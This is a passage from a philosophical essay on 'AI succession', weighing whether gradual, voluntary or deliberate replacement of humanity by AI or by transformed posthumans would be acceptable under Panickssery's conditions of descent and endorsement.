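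Her conditions don't require biology or slowness for their own sake. Readers asked whether she would accept a computer simulation that ran her family's evolution forward very quickly and then released the descendants into the world. She thought this might be fine if the simulated people were faithful copies and every generation lived a life as real as ours, because she values her children independently of the grandchildren they might have. She was less sure about editing her own genes one by one until she became her own remote descendant, but leaned towards accepting it if she could seriously reflect on each step. She doubts that AI developers are building anything like this.

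Our judgments about these examples must depend mostly on endorsement, and our own history doesn't meet that condition, because no generation of apes considered the next and approved of it. We might say that evolution was acceptable because nobody was in charge of it, but that people who deliberately change their successors need consent. That would explain why a change could be objectionable when a company causes it, even if the same amount of change would be innocent when it happens by itself.

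Some people who reject AI succession want to change the human line very quickly. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel then said yes, but added that he wants technology to let people change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres observes that this wider group wants posthumans to be extensions of us. If a few people transformed themselves within decades and came to dominate everyone else, the result would be a kind of replacement, even though the new rulers were human by descent. Panickssery's conditions would rule this out for much the same reason that they rule out the llamas.

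A slow and voluntary transition to AI is harder to judge. Imagine that in each generation a tenth of couples decided to raise an AI instead of a child, while the rest had just enough children to replace themselves. Nobody would be killed, sterilised or deceived, but the human population would fall below 1% of its starting size after 44 generations, or 1,100 years. Each AI would have grown up in a family that wanted it, and could have learned its parents' language and taken over their unfinished work. Panickssery's verdict would depend on whether an AI raised by a couple comes from them in the sense she cares about. If upbringing is enough, her objection does not rule out humanity ending this way. If birth is required, she is relying on descent, and has to explain why it should matter so much once our distant descendants no longer resemble us.
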